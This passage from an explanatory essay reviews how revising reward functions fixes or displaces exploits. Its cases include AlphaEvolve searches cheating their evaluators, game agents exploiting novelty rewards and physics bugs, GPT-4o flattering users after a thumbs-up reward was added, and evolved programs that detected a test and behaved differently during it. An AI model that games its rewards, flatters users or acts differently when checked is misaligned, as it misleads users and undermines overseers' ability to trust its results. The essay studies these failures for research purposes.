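The developers had seen many of these tricks before the study and described them in the prompt of a critique agent, a language model that reads an experiment's set-up before the search begins and points out weaknesses that match known exploits. Users could also run a short local test of the evaluation function. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common exploits effectively and helped participants find flaws in their evaluation functions sooner. Exploits still emerged regularly once the search was running. One participant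 said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Like the safety instructions in DrEureka, the agent's prompt covers only problems that someone has already thought of.

Participants looked for the remaining exploits in the score chart and in pictures of the point sets or graphs that the programs had built. They then changed the experiment and started again. One participant's log for a single problem lists a series of short runs, followed by runs of several days.

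Some revisions were meant to help the search. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible, but the score did not show whether the search was getting closer. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions and setting a high penalty for each missed edge. The penalty must be high enough that a complete solution scores best. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score to be minimised is the number of hyperplanes plus p for each missed edge. If p is 0.1, dropping a hyperplane that alone slices five edges lowers the score by 1 and raises it by only 0.5, so an incomplete solution scores best. If p is above 1, adding a hyperplane for any missed edge lowers the score, so the best solution is complete.

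The repairs in this study mostly changed the reward. In some experiments they evidently worked, because participants published several papers on their discoveries, and mathematicians can check a construction without relying on its score. In others, participants closed one loophole and then found another, so the problem was displaced. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often each happened, and they didn't run a comparison without the critique agent. They acknowledge that evidence for the effectiveness of their tools is limited. They all work at Google DeepMind, and their participants had no strict computing budget, so a failed run set participants back less than it would most researchers.

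### Repairs in two games and a fusion reactor

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by machine-learning systems, most of them from the researchers involved. Several describe both the failure and the repair.

In the simplest case, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it for every screen that differed by more than a set threshold from all the screens it had seen. The agent went outdoors but stopped in the starting town, at a spot with flowers, moving water and people walking about. The animations there kept producing new screens, which earned reward more easily than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

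This change to the reward removed the unintended behaviour. The repair was easy because anyone watching could see the agent standing by the flowers, and because the cause was a single number, the threshold. The threshold still has to fall within a range. If it were too high, a new place that resembles an old one would earn nothing, and the agent would lose the help that the bonus was supposed to give.

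In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), two teams of agents played in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls, and the hiders got a head start. The first version of the playground had no boundary, and the hiders learned to win every time by picking up a wall and running away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers changed both the environment and the reward by enclosing the playground and adding a penalty for leaving it.

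The agents stopped running away, and for a while they did what the researchers had hoped. Hiders barricaded doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers found they could stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the playground at an angle that forced it through the wall.

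Box surfing is unrelated to the repair, except that the game now lasted long enough for the agents to discover it. In the ramp trick, however, the hiders used a corner that the repair had created, since an unbounded playground has none. The rule systems of SocioHack could not produce a case like this, because their patches only forbid things.

The third case took place in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but partly by using coils that serve another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it. The retrained network controlled the plasma without the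 strain.

Here the repair changed the environment, and the behaviour again disappeared. As with the protected tests in Wu and Tang's experiments, no penalty was needed once the opportunity was removed. That isn't always possible. In the key puzzle, the agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key is using an action it needs for the task, so a designer can't take that action away. The tokamak case also depended on people who knew the machine, because a measure of plasma stability would not have shown the strain.

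### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed a reward that had been working reasonably well. The resulting version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

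A restraint can weaken in this way even if nobody touches it. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.2 more than a flattering one, while each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 0.4 more. If one new signal has 20% of the total weight and the primary signal 80%, the honest answer wins by

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

If both new signals are present with 20% each, the flattering answer wins by

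0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Testing each signal separately would find no problem. This fits OpenAI's report that each change looked beneficial on its own, though the company calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that left out one change at a time.

The checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
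| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the model mainly because the trial users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had just become part of the reward. A model that has learned to please its raters should do well in both, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy. The expert testers, who were not using that measure, were uneasy about the model. Their unease turned out to be better evidence than the trial, although they had not been told to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned with the model's tone.

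The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT‑4o update is an example of a fault that the summary missed, although here the revision had made the fault worse. The rollback removed the new behaviour by discarding the revision, along with any improvements it contained, but did not repair the reward. The longer-lasting repair was to the tests. OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even if the user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, it also promised to refine its training techniques to steer models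 away from sycophancy. Neither account gives a measured rate of sycophancy before or after the rollback.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI corrected a reward in a case it described a year later. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models used more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Users and employees noticed the change, but no benchmark score fell.

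OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing these words higher.

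Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as mentions of creatures became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred. It also describes how the habit can sustain itself when developers reuse the model's answers as examples for later training, because the model then learns the habit again from its own text.

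OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

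The repair changed the reward and the training data, but it came too late for GPT-5.5. The prompt instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back. Only a model trained from the start without the faulty signal could show whether the repair worked, and the account includes no figures for such a model. The filter may also be too narrow, because a list of creatures won't catch other verbal habits the model may have learned from the same reward. The search through the data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

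### Which cases become public

These cases are poor evidence of how often a repair succeeds. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because the behaviour was surprising, which would leave out rewards that worked after one small correction.

Selective publication can make revisions to reward functions look much less successful than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers make 1,000 revisions, of which 900 work and 100 lead to a new exploit. If one in ten of the exploits is published, but only one in 300 of the successes, a reader will find ten failures and three successes. Failures then make up 77% of the published cases, but only 10% of all cases.

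Published cases can also make revision look more successful than it is. A company has little reason to describe a fault that it can't fix and that outsiders haven't noticed; ChatGPT's users had already seen both the flattery and the goblins. Researchers who publish a reward as part of a finished system, as in the driving papers, tend to leave out the versions that failed. Assuming that published cases only overstate failure would therefore not correct the count.

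The four results of a revision are also not equally likely to be reported. A case in which the agent stops learning is dull to retell, and a fault that the summary misses can't be reported until somebody sees it by other means. Dharna and colleagues retell one such discovery, by Wilke and colleagues (2001), who worked with self-copying computer programs and wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up the copying. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. The researchers found out only because they were also measuring the rate outside the test.

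Even the order of events can be uncertain. In a set of StarCraft II battles, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, and the agents let the enemies' shields regenerate to damage them again. In a second exploit, the agents ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues write in one place that the second exploit followed the repair of the first, which would make it a clear case of displacement. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls the second exploit from the first experiments without reward shaping, and the shield exploit depends on a shaped reward. The two exploits may therefore have arisen under different rewards, and the second may not have resulted from repairing the first.

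Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection of cases that retraining a model against each newly found exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses. The cases show that such repairs don't always suffice. They are weaker evidence of what usually happens, and some of the examples cited for the conclusion don't involve a repair. In one, a language model steered every story towards a wedding party because its reward model scored weddings highly, and the account describes no attempt to fix this.

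Measuring how often revision removes unintended behaviour would require a record of every revision, including the uneventful ones. Bäuerle and colleagues came close to having such a record, since they logged the evaluation function and results of all 2,300 experiments. Someone could count from the logs how many restarts followed an exploit and how many of the restarted searches found another, but the study used the logs only as background to its interviews.
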